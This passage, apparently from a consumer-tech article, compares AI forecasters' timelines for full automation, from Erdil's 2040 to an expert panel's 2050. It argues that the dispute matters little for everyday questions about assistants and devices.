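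Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has much longer timelines, with a median of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), released on November 27. Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that AI will set off a self-reinforcing burst of progress within three years, using roughly the chips that already exist. Kokotajlo, the other guest, puts the chance above 50%. The expert panel is more cautious still. In the spring, its median was 2050 for AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all desk work, at no more than five times the cost of human labor, assuming such AI arrives this century.

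Erdil's forecast of 2040 for AI that can do everything people do leaves room for assistants to change a lot before then. For 2027, he expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, and AI that can control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed. A model that can work out an unfamiliar game from the screen could probably also work out a badly designed insurance website, which today's assistants often can't do reliably. So even on Erdil's timeline, today's assistants could look limited by 2029.

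The dispute over whether superintelligence will arrive in 2027 or 2040 is mostly about the last and hardest parts of human work, which few people need from an assistant. It also has no bearing on some of the questions that matter most to consumers, such as when the owner of an iPhone 14 should buy a new phone, or whether the lights of a family with a Sonos speaker will still respond after the next update.
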